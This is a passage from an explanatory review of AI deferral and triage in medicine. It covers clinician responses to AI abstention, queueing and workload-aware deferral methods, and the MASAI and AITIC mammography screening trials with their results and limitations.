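Experience with AI may have made a larger difference. Missed treatments rose from 35% to 37% among the 78 participants who had used AI in their clinical work, and from 30% to 43% among the others. The team did not test these results for statistical significance because the subgroups were too small. The participants who had used AI were also older and more often physicians, so something other than familiarity with AI could explain the difference.

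### Wildlife photographs and a message that helped

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Most such pictures are empty because wind or heat set off the camera, and the animals in the rest may be distant or camouflaged.

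The AI deferred when its score fell between two thresholds. This kind of rule is simpler than CoDoC and preceded it. At the chosen setting, the AI deferred about 1% of images. The team estimated that this would reduce the images needing human review from about 109,000 a month to 1,000.

Each participant judged 80 deferred images, 20 under each of four conditions. The screen showed no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both. The team balanced the set so that the AI was right on exactly half the images, so its predictions were uninformative on average.

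Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from an average of 60.2% in the two conditions without it to 57.8% in the two with it. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, accuracy fell to 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The AI's correct predictions helped participants less than its wrong ones hurt them. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to people and the AI tending to fail on the same images. Most participants already agreed with the AI when it was right, so they had little to gain, but they were often unsure when it was wrong, which made them easier to mislead. The Michigan cases show a similar overlap. Clinicians without AI chose the right treatment 76% of the time on the questions the model mostly got right and 62% of the time on those it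 got wrong. Clinicians therefore tend to be less reliable than usual on the hard questions the AI passes to them.

Bondi and colleagues believe the deferral message helped because participants took it as a sign of a difficult image and concentrated harder. They did not record how long people spent on each image, so this remains a guess.

### Why one message helped and the other did not

The tasks differ in what extra effort can achieve. Someone who looks longer at a photograph may spot an animal on the horizon, but a clinician who rereads a vignette finds the same facts and still has to weigh evidence that may support several diagnoses.

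In the Serengeti experiment, the AI hid its whole answer or none of it. In the Michigan experiment, it usually hid one answer of three, so the clinician still had the other two scores. A product that reports many findings on one X-ray and abstains on a single finding is closer to the Michigan experiment, while a system that passes a whole mammogram to a reader without a score is closer to the Serengeti one.

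The participants also differed. Bondi and colleagues recruited members of the public, and they warn that their result may not hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two specialists who took the same survey also did better when they saw the deferral message, but two people are too few to show whether specialists in general would.

The Michigan and Serengeti experiments made slightly different comparisons. The Michigan clinicians did their baseline cases before they had heard of the AI. The Serengeti participants already knew about the AI when they judged images with no message, and they also saw images with AI predictions in the same session. The Serengeti experiment therefore measures the effect of announcing a deferral, while the Michigan experiment measures the combined effect of introducing an AI and having it abstain. Michigan had no group in which the AI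 withheld predictions without a message, so its results can't be used to determine how much of the harm came from the announcement.

The results may also conflict less than they seem, because Bondi and colleagues analysed accuracy without separating missed animals from false sightings. The Michigan clinicians also looked nearly unaffected when judged by diagnostic accuracy alone.

In a third experiment, described in the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), Hemmer and colleagues found that performance and satisfaction improved when an AI delegated tasks to people, whether or not those people knew about the delegation.

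### What this does to simulated results

A simulation based on stored decisions would have predicted that clinicians miss 31% of needed treatments on the withheld questions in Michigan, but the measured figure was 42%. For the Serengeti images, it would have underestimated how well people did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, researchers cannot correct a simulation by subtracting a standard amount.

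In the invented CoDoC example, even a modest change in clinicians' behaviour could cancel the combined system's gain. If the miss rate rose by 11 percentage points, as it did for treatments in Michigan, clinicians would miss about three more of the 30 deferred cancers, which is enough to do so. This is only an indication of scale, because radiologists reading mammograms may respond quite differently from hospital clinicians treating breathlessness.

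Researchers still rely on the assumption, partly because a trial of every new design would be slow and expensive. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated emergency care in which software hides its weaker predictions. They acknowledge that the effects on clinicians' trust and decisions need more research. Simulation is a reasonable way to discard bad designs early, but it is weaker evidence that a design is safe, particularly when the result is a single accuracy figure.

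Even when clinicians aren't told that the AI has abstained, deferral can change their decisions by changing the mix of cases they see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

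The team then asked 226 online participants to sort 150 deferred galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when the two types were equally common, but only 62% when nine in ten images were smooth. They also made more errors on non-smooth galaxies when those were the more common type. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix, began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers, and wrongly switched.

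Screening readers know that cancer is rare, so they may not make this mistake. They would still need to learn what mix of cases to expect once the software has removed the easy ones. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that the deferred cases may be unbalanced, but they did not test whether a warning helps.

### From vignettes to a busy ward

The typical Michigan participant finished the survey in about 20 minutes and saw three or four abstentions. A clinician on a ward might see hundreds over several months, between interruptions and with other patients waiting. Clinicians could learn to treat the message as neutral, as the small rise among AI-experienced participants might suggest, or they could stop noticing it. Jabbour and colleagues think formal training might reduce the undertreatment, and the pressure of real decisions could change how much clinicians rely on the AI.

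A vignette also ends with one decision. In the Paris hospital, a senior staff member reviewed each patient after the first assessment, and more than half of the patients had a detailed chest CT scan, nearly always within 12 hours of admission. Doctors could also see whether a patient improved on diuretics. With a real patient, clinicians would probably have later given some of the treatments they omitted in the survey, although Ray and colleagues found that most of the difference in deaths arose within a few days of admission. An abstention might also prompt a clinician to order another test, an option the survey did not offer.

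The hand-picked withholding rule adds to the uncertainty, because real software would hide some correct predictions that would have helped clinicians and show more of the wrong ones, some of which would mislead them. A hospital could measure the combined effect by comparing how often clinicians missed needed treatments in similar patients before and after it switched on the predictions and abstention messages. The software would also run during the first period, but with its output hidden.

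## Deferral rules for reviewers with limited time

CoDoC doesn't account for how many cases are already waiting for a clinician when it decides whether to defer another. If software defers cases faster than clinicians can read them, the backlog grows until the service adds staff, cuts the deferral rate or lets the AI's answers go out unreviewed. Delays become long well before deferrals outpace clinicians.

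### How a queue responds to a few more deferrals

Suppose that 20 cases an hour arrive at an AI system, and that one reviewer can read 10 an hour. The standard model of a queue with a single server gives the average time from deferral to finished review:

*mean time to completion = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)*

The service rate is the 10 cases an hour that the reviewer can read, and the arrival rate is the number of cases the AI defers each hour. If the AI defers 40% of 20 cases an hour, eight reach the reviewer each hour, and the mean time for a deferred case to come back is 1/(10 − 8), or half an hour. If it defers 47.5%, 9.5 arrive each hour and the mean time is 1/(10 − 9.5), or two hours. An extra 1.5 cases an hour therefore quadruples the mean time.

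| Deferral rate | Cases deferred per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Average cases waiting or in review | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 60% | 1.5 | 15 minutes |
| 40% | 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 45% | 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 47.5% | 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours |
| 50% | 10 | 100% | No stable average | No stable average |

Reading a case takes six minutes on average, and the rest of the turnaround time is waiting. Queues form even when the reviewer has spare capacity overall, because cases sometimes arrive in clusters, some take unusually long to read, and the reviewer can't use quiet periods to read cases that haven't arrived yet.

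The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. It also assumes a reviewer who is always available, a queue with no maximum length, and enough time for the queue to settle into a steady pattern. Some of these assumptions fail every day in a hospital. The reading rate may also change, because deferral tends to select difficult cases. If harder cases slowed the reviewer to nine cases an hour, the mean time at 40% deferral would double to an hour, and at 47.5% the reviewer would never catch up.

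*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared a queue model with timestamps from an academic medical centre in Chicago. The software there moved CT scans with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, to the front of the queue but cleared no cases. Arrivals fitted the model's assumption almost perfectly, and reading times fitted it well for most scans but less well for those that showed a clot. In working hours, the model predicted that reports on patients with clots would come 29.6 minutes sooner, and they came 22.2 minutes sooner. At other times, it predicted they would come about two minutes sooner, and the team found no significant change.

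The team's averages imply that three radiologists would be busy about 94% of the time during working hours and 64% at other times, which explains why moving scans to the front of the queue helped only during working hours. But the timestamps did not show how many radiologists were on duty. The department usually had three or four, and with four the model predicted almost no saving even during working hours, so its agreement with the observed results is less impressive than it looks. The team also had to drop about a third of the scans because their recorded completion times were later than their report times.

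AI triage software reorders the queue but does not give reviewers more time to read. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) calls such software double-edged because it speeds up the diagnosis of its target conditions by delaying the diagnosis of others.

### Assigning cases within fixed limits

A simple way to respect reviewers' limits is to send each case to the best reader who can still take one. This can use up a good reader's time on cases that another reader would get right almost as often. Suppose Anna and Ben can each take one more case. Anna would be right 90% of the time on case A and 85% on case B, while Ben would be right 88% of the time on A and 60% on B. If A comes first and goes to Anna, Ben gets B, and they can expect 1.50 right answers between them. If Ben takes A and Anna takes B, they can expect 1.73.

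Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, address limited reviewer time by assigning a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work. Their method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely the AI and each expert are to be right about each case. It then searches for the assignment with the lowest expected penalty for errors, where misses and false alarms can carry different penalties. Each expert has a limit on the number of cases they can take from the batch. A manager can change these limits when someone is on leave, without retraining the system.

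DeCCaF was tested on bank fraud rather than medicine, using computer-generated account applications modelled on real ones and nine simulated fraud analysts. It cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.40 units, compared with 3.63 for an earlier method that gave the best analyst a full workload first and 4.0 for random assignment. The AI received only about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, so the result is about dividing work well among people. It doesn't estimate how much work the AI could take over.

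Alves and colleagues also point out a risk in methods that train the diagnostic AI and the deferral rule together. These methods do not penalise the AI for errors on the cases it defers, so it may be particularly bad at them. This becomes a problem if a reader is absent and the AI has to decide those cases.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, set a different kind of limit, a long-run share of cases for each person or AI model. Their rule maximises accuracy within those shares by giving each case to whichever has the highest value of

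*expected accuracy − price of capacity*

The penalty for assigning a case to a reader rises when the reader has had more than the agreed share of cases and falls when the reader has had less. If a radiologist's share is 10%, each case she receives adds 0.9 to a running total and each case that goes elsewhere subtracts 0.1, down to a minimum of zero. The system multiplies that total by a chosen constant to get her penalty. She therefore tends to receive the cases on which she has the largest advantage over the AI.

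In the medical example, two AI classifiers trained at different hospitals divided 2,000 pathology images from a third. When the deferral rule gave each classifier half the images, the error rate was roughly 23%, lower than with random assignment. An optimistic benchmark that had no workload limits and had already learned from the test images reached 16%. No pathologist took part, but in another experiment Wu and colleagues used a real person's answers. A human annotator and an AI model divided noisy photographs of everyday objects, and the rule again beat random assignment.

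Limiting the share of cases sent to a busy reviewer is weak protection, because the number of cases still rises with arrivals. In the queue example, a 40% share meant eight cases an hour, but if arrivals rose from 20 to 25 an hour, it would mean 10, and the reviewer could no longer keep up. The method also learns from the true answer to each case and assumes that answer arrives immediately, which is not the case in cancer screening.

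### Deferring less as the queue grows

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, make the deferral rule depend on the number of cases already waiting. They minimise the total cost of wrong AI answers, expert reviews and waiting, and the queue has a maximum length. The system defers a case when

*cost of a wrong answer × chance that the AI is wrong > cost of one more review*

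The right-hand side includes the delay that one more case would cause for later ones, so it rises with the length of the queue. The main experiments set the penalty at 1 unit for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each step of waiting. The experts finished a review in 35% of the steps. With these settings and an empty queue, deferring an answer isn't worthwhile if it has more than about a 69% chance of being right, and this threshold falls as the queue grows.

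When the queue reaches its maximum of eight waiting cases, the system cannot defer at all, and the AI's answer goes out however doubtful it is. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but in diagnosis clinicians would be least likely to see the AI's errors when the department was busiest, unless the hospital let cases wait longer or called in another reader.

The system also has to estimate the AI's accuracy while in use, but it only gets feedback on answers that an expert reviews. If the AI gets a few early cases right by luck, the system could overestimate its accuracy, stop deferring similar cases, and never correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until experts have reviewed enough cases.

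They tested the method on language models' answers to mathematics problems and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, the models' confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 of a model's attempts agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. A rule that treated this confidence as accurate led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the new method. The experts in these tests were simulated and always right, so the tests leave out one of the main difficulties of deferral in medicine, which is that clinicians also make mistakes.

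### Readers who tire

Fatigue is another reason to limit deferrals, because each case a reader takes may make the next reading worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that maximises accuracy over a whole session of 100 or 200 images, subject to a minimum and a maximum share of images for the human. Training increasingly penalises deferral if the human's average share exceeds the maximum, and increasingly rewards it if the share falls below the minimum. The limits therefore hold on average, and an individual session can fall outside them.

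FALCON learns from simulated readers whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls in an S-shaped curve. For images of colon tissue, the simulated readers began at 80–90% accuracy, peaked at 90–100% and ended at 60–70%. The system tracks how many images the reader has already judged, so it can save the reader for difficult images later in the session.

The gains were modest on the biomedical images. Averaged over all possible divisions of work, accuracy on colon tissue was 84.1%, compared with 83.2% for the best earlier method. On microscope images of mouse bone it was 86.1%, up from 84.6%, and on photographs of everyday objects it was 74.0%, up from 71.0%. The gains were larger when readers tired quickly. When a reader stayed above 80% accuracy throughout, sharing the work had no clear benefit over leaving it all to the human or the AI.

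These readers also made their mistakes at random, as often on easy images as on hard ones. This makes deferral look more effective than it would be with real clinicians, who tend to struggle with the same images as the AI. The colon dataset contains separate labels from three pathologists, but Zhang and colleagues used the majority label as the truth and did not model the pathologists' individual errors.

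Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist tiring over the working day. Their system also maximises accuracy, but it is more flexible because it learns how a reader's accuracy changes over time and updates its estimate from the reader's recent results. It places no limit on the number of deferred cases, so it could send an alert radiologist far more cases than she has time to read. If it has almost stopped deferring cases because she was tired, it also gets few new results from which to detect that she has recovered.

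They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled small photographs of objects such as cats and lorries. Compared with a rule that ignored time, the new method raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. Each person had given only 200 answers, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant.

Among these five methods, only those of Wu and colleagues and Mou and colleagues were tested on answers from real people, who were labelling ordinary photographs. The answers were recorded in advance, so nobody responded to a deferral. None of the five papers reports a trial in a clinic, and Mou and colleagues say that testing with real clinicians is necessary before any high-stakes use.

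### Whether a borrowed fatigue curve can set a quota

Zhang and colleagues did try a curve based on real radiologists, taken from a 1997 paper by Cowley and Gale on reading mammograms. They report that the rate of correct recalls in that paper fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They then gave a simulated reader of colon tissue the same decline, and FALCON again beat the other methods. This shows that the method can cope with a decline of that shape, but it gives little guidance on how many cases a radiologist should read.

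Part of the problem is that the curve describes one kind of error. In screening, where about 0.6% of women have cancer, a 12-percentage-point fall in sensitivity would lower overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The colon simulation used the same curve to lower accuracy on every image. A quota for mammograms would have to weigh missed cancers and false alarms separately, and the two may not worsen at the same rate.

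Published curves also measure tiredness in different ways. The workshop study that Mou and colleagues cite tracked specificity by time of day. Their simulated radiologist is based on a study by Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) of trainee radiologists, whose performance fell during each working day, partly recovered after a midday break and recovered less towards the end of the week. Curves plotted against time of day or day of the week can't show where to set a limit on cases per session, such as 60. Zhang and colleagues also assumed wide ranges for their simulated readers, with the steepest decline anywhere between the 25th and 50th case.

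The right quota would also depend on the AI's accuracy. Suppose the 1997 decline were steady and the service stopped deferring cases to the radiologist once the AI became the better reader. An AI that scored 75% on the same measure would overtake her after 25 cases, and one that scored 70% would do so after about 67. Giving her a rest or bringing in a fresh colleague might work better than either cutoff, but FALCON's model doesn't include those options.

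One possible remedy is to update the estimate from each reader's own results. In Mou and colleagues' experiments with photographs, withholding all such feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points when the simulated reader followed the pattern seen in training. Feedback mattered more when the reader departed from that pattern, as a radiologist probably would from a curve measured in another hospital. The team tested feedback that arrived ten images late, a much shorter delay than a screening service would face.

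A service could measure fatigue in its own readers, but cancers are too rare for it to set individual limits quickly. If a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and 30 show cancer, she will read about 15 of those in the first half of each session and 15 in the second half, counted across the year. If her sensitivity dropped from 78% to 66% between the halves, she would find about 12 cancers in the first and 10 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pooling data from all the service's readers would give a firmer estimate, but it would be more useful for deciding when everyone should take a break than for setting one radiologist's quota.

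## The Swedish trial in which AI chose between one reader and two

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested triage on women as they came for screening, rather than on stored images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led from Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden either to standard double reading or to AI triage, in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists. Radiologists still read every mammogram in the AI group, but they did 44% fewer readings in total and found 29% more cancers than with standard double reading.

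### How the software divided the readings

Most of the women were aged 40 to 74 and came for screening every 18 months to two years. After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each exam to a group. 172 women opted out. The radiologists knew which group they were reading, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

In the AI group, a commercial product called Transpara gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The vendor had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of exams at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10. For the 0.7% of exams that the software failed to score, the service went back to double reading.

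Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were supposed to turn on the marks only after judging the images themselves. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In either group, a reader could refer a difficult exam to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

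*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women and breaks down the AI group by score.

| AI score | Exams | Readers | Cancers found | Exams per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
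| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The software therefore directed the second readings to the exams where they were most likely to matter. The first row leaves out any cancers that the single radiologist missed, so it does not show that a service could safely clear the lowest-scoring exams without a reader. About a quarter of the recalls among women who scored 1 to 9 were for symptoms they had reported, such as a lump. A service that cleared these exams without a reader would need another way to act on such reports.

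A radiologist read every exam, but the design carried some risk that the software's errors would go uncorrected. Lång and colleagues showed readers the scores to bias them, expecting fewer false alarms on low-scoring exams and fewer missed cancers on high-scoring ones. But if the software gave a cancer a low score, the only person who could catch the error had already seen that score and might look less carefully.

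Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false positive rate did not rise. That is reassuring about wrong alarms, but a reader who trusts a falsely low score misses a cancer without adding a false positive. Readers didn't follow every alarm. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that readers recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top-scoring group, despite the instruction.

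### More cancers found, with no more false alarms

The team could have stopped the trial after the safety analysis if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. Results for all the women came out in 2025, and in January 2026 *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up.

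| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
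| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Nearly all the extra recalls were of women who had cancer. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. There were also 23 more in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. Some never would, and finding those can lead to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of the main in situ type, where this risk is greatest.

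The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes as typically more aggressive. It was chosen because a higher detection rate alone can't show that a service is missing fewer dangerous cancers, since some of the extra cancers it finds might have stayed harmless.

Interval cancers are an imprecise measure of reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Many of the others were subtle, invisible or not yet there, so even excellent readers would not have caught them at screening. The measure is also slow. Nearly five years passed between the first woman's screening and the published result, long enough for a vendor to update its software several times.

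### Why 12% fewer interval cancers is not proof of a reduction

The AI group had 11 (12%) fewer interval cancers, a difference that can easily arise by chance when each group has about 90 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives an absolute reduction of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

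MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, and its margin was a 20% increase in interval cancers. Lång and colleagues say they set this margin with the workload in mind, so it partly reflects how much extra risk they would accept for fewer readings. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

AI-supported reading narrowly met the test for non-inferiority, with an upper limit of 1.18 against a margin of 1.20. Under a standard approximation that reproduces the published interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the limit above the margin. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper limit would have been about 1.33 and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority. The 12% difference therefore helped to establish non-inferiority, although it does not establish a reduction.

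Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*). A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also calls the reduction nonsignificant. Lund University announced the result less carefully, under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 vs. 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 vs. 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

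The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it isn't separate evidence that screening missed fewer cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening.

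Finding 76 more cancers may have reduced interval cancers, but by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have appeared at the next screen, when they might have been larger, and others might never have caused harm. Lång says in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team plans to study the next screening round. If AI led to earlier diagnoses, women in the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in that round.

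### Triage and detection support in one package

In the AI group, the software assigned most exams to one reader instead of two, showed readers a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Readers were also told to recall people with the highest scores. The trial measured the combined effect of these differences from the control group, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

Triage alone may well have caused some cancers to be missed. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. The loss from triage should have been smaller than that, because the software sent the exams most likely to show cancer to two readers. The scores and marks presumably more than made up for this loss.

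A Spanish study of 11,998 women, which Hernström and colleagues discuss, offers some support for this explanation. Two readers with AI support read every exam, so there was no triage. Among women who had ordinary mammograms, the detection rate was 8.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.7 among matched women screened earlier. The study was not randomised, but a similar gain without triage suggests that AI support accounted for much of the increase in detection in Sweden. A service that adopted only the triage, to save on readings, could find fewer cancers than before.

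A trial could separate the effects of triage and detection support by randomising women to triage, detection support, both or neither. The Lund team is instead running the same software on the control group's stored exams, according to Allegretto. It can then compare how radiologists handled low-scoring exams when they could and could not see the score. If they missed a larger share of the cancers in these exams when they could see the score, the scores had made them less careful.

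Practice may also have helped raise detection. The increase was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to read with AI and came to trust it more. Subtracting the earlier counts from the later ones gives rough rates for the remaining women. Detection with AI rose from 6.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 to about 7.2 among the rest, while detection in the control group fell from 5.1 to about 4.6. Learning to use AI can't easily explain the fall in the control group, so chance probably accounts for part of the widening gap. Growing trust could also become a problem, and Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results might encourage readers to rely on AI too much.

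### One reading centre and one product

The women attended four screening sites, but radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all the mammograms. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines, and the team tested one version of one AI product in a single round of screening. Sweden recalls fewer women than Norway, and this trial recalled about 2%. Sweden also screens more often than England, so a missed cancer in England has longer to grow before the next screen.

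The 16 radiologists were experienced. Eleven read more than 5,000 screening exams a year, and 14 had more than five years' practice. The unit allowed only those with more than two years' experience to read alone. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists reader experience among the reasons the results may not apply elsewhere. Less experienced readers might dismiss fewer of the software's false alarms, and most of their exams would have no second reader.

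An average result can also hide a type of cancer that the software handles poorly. Detection rose for most types, but radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it. These tumours can be hard to see on a mammogram, and Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software tends to score them low. An earlier study of stored images did not support this explanation, and the difference may be chance. If the difference is real, triage would be assigning a single reader to cancers that particularly need a second.

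Many Swedish regions have already started to adopt the method. Lång told Lund University that starting is easy because a service only has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. According to the 2023 safety analysis, services would also need a system to monitor the software's performance.

### From readings saved to hours saved

The 44% figure refers to the number of readings. Lång and colleagues did not measure how long radiologists spent on them. From the first 80,000 women's results, they estimated that using AI saved the equivalent of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming that a radiologist reads 50 exams an hour regardless of difficulty.

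MASAI removed second readings only for exams with lower scores, and those readings tend to be quick. In Germany, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams that AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Suppose that a reading takes 30 seconds for a score of 1 to 9 and two minutes for a score of 10 (invented figures). Leaving consensus meetings aside, the Swedish rule would then cut readings by 46% but reading time by only 38%. Readers might also slow down when nobody will check their work, or speed up when they see a low score. Turning on the marks adds a step too, and Hovda and colleagues consider the overall effect of AI support on reading time uncertain.

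Consensus meetings take much longer per exam than individual readings, but MASAI's workload count adds only two readings for each meeting, one for each radiologist present. Hovda and colleagues report that a meeting in Norway takes an average of 2 minutes 12 seconds per exam and occupies two or three radiologists, while an individual reading averages 41 seconds. In their calculations, they allowed one minute per reading, rounded meetings up to five minutes for two and a half radiologists, and allowed an hour to assess each recalled woman.

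Applying those allowances to the numbers of readings, meetings and recalls in MASAI gives a rough estimate of the radiologists' time.

| Radiologist hours (estimated) | Double reading | AI-supported reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second readings | 1,762 | 954 | −46% |
| Consensus meetings | 408 | 421 | +3% |
| Assessing recalled women | 1,027 | 1,110 | +8% |
| Total | 3,197 | 2,485 | −22% |

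On this estimate, AI saves about 700 hours per 53,000 women, but the percentage of time saved is half the percentage reduction in readings. Using the average times measured in Norway for readings and meetings lowers the time saved to 19%. Swedish clinics may need more or less than an hour for each recalled woman. The extra assessment time is also worthwhile, since almost all of it went to women who had cancer.

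The saving depends on radiologists not sending more exams to consensus meetings. Lång and colleagues had worried that anxiety about reading alone or a need to discuss the software's marks would lead them to send more, but the consensus rate was 3.8% with AI and 3.7% without. Norway's rate is already higher, at 7.2%, because every exam that either reader finds slightly suspicious goes to a meeting. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise to 10% would take another 1.2 radiologist-years annually, more than a third of what the country would save by replacing one of its two readers with AI.

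Screen reading takes up only 9% of radiologists' time at the Norwegian centres, so a 44% cut in reading time would free about 4% of their working hours. Some of that time would have to go to testing the software locally and checking its performance, which Hovda and colleagues note often falls to the same radiologists.

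## The Spanish trial in which AI cleared nearly two thirds of mammograms

In MASAI, a radiologist read even the lowest-scoring mammograms. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested letting software clear those exams alone. Compared with standard double reading, this strategy required 64% fewer readings and found 15% more cancers. It also led to 15% more recalls, an increase that exceeded the trial's non-inferiority margin.

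A team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of Reina Sofía University Hospital published the results in March 2026 as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*.

### One exam, two strategies

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the fullest account of the numbers. The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who came for their two-yearly screening between March 2022 and January 2024. Each woman's exam went through both strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara, the same product as in MASAI, scored it from 1 to 10. The software cleared exams that scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists with AI support read those that scored 8 to 10.

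| Outcome | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared without a reader | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 (6.3 per 1,000) | 228 (7.3 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | about 1,501 (4.8%) | about 1,723 (5.5%) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | about 1,303 (4.2%) | about 1,495 (4.8%) |

Dividing the number of cancers found by the positive predictive value, which was 13.19% for double reading and 13.23% for the AI strategy, gives the number of women recalled.

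The software cleared 63.6% of exams, less than the 70% expected from the vendor's scale. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, about 77% of exams scored 1 to 7. A service that copies another's threshold may therefore not clear the same share of exams.

The share also depends on which women take part. The trial excluded women with breast implants and women with signs or symptoms of cancer, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2021). Even without those groups, some women's exams are harder to clear. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied the same product at Johns Hopkins in the United States. The tool rated 64% of exams as low risk among women with no earlier breast procedures, but only 52% among women who had had breast surgery or had a metal clip left from a biopsy.

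### The recall test that the AI strategy failed

The non-inferiority margin was a 5% relative difference. For recalls, this allowed about 75 more than the 1,501 under double reading. The AI strategy produced about 222 more, an increase of 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval lies above 5%, so the increase exceeded the margin, and the failure to show non-inferiority cannot be attributed to too few women in the trial.

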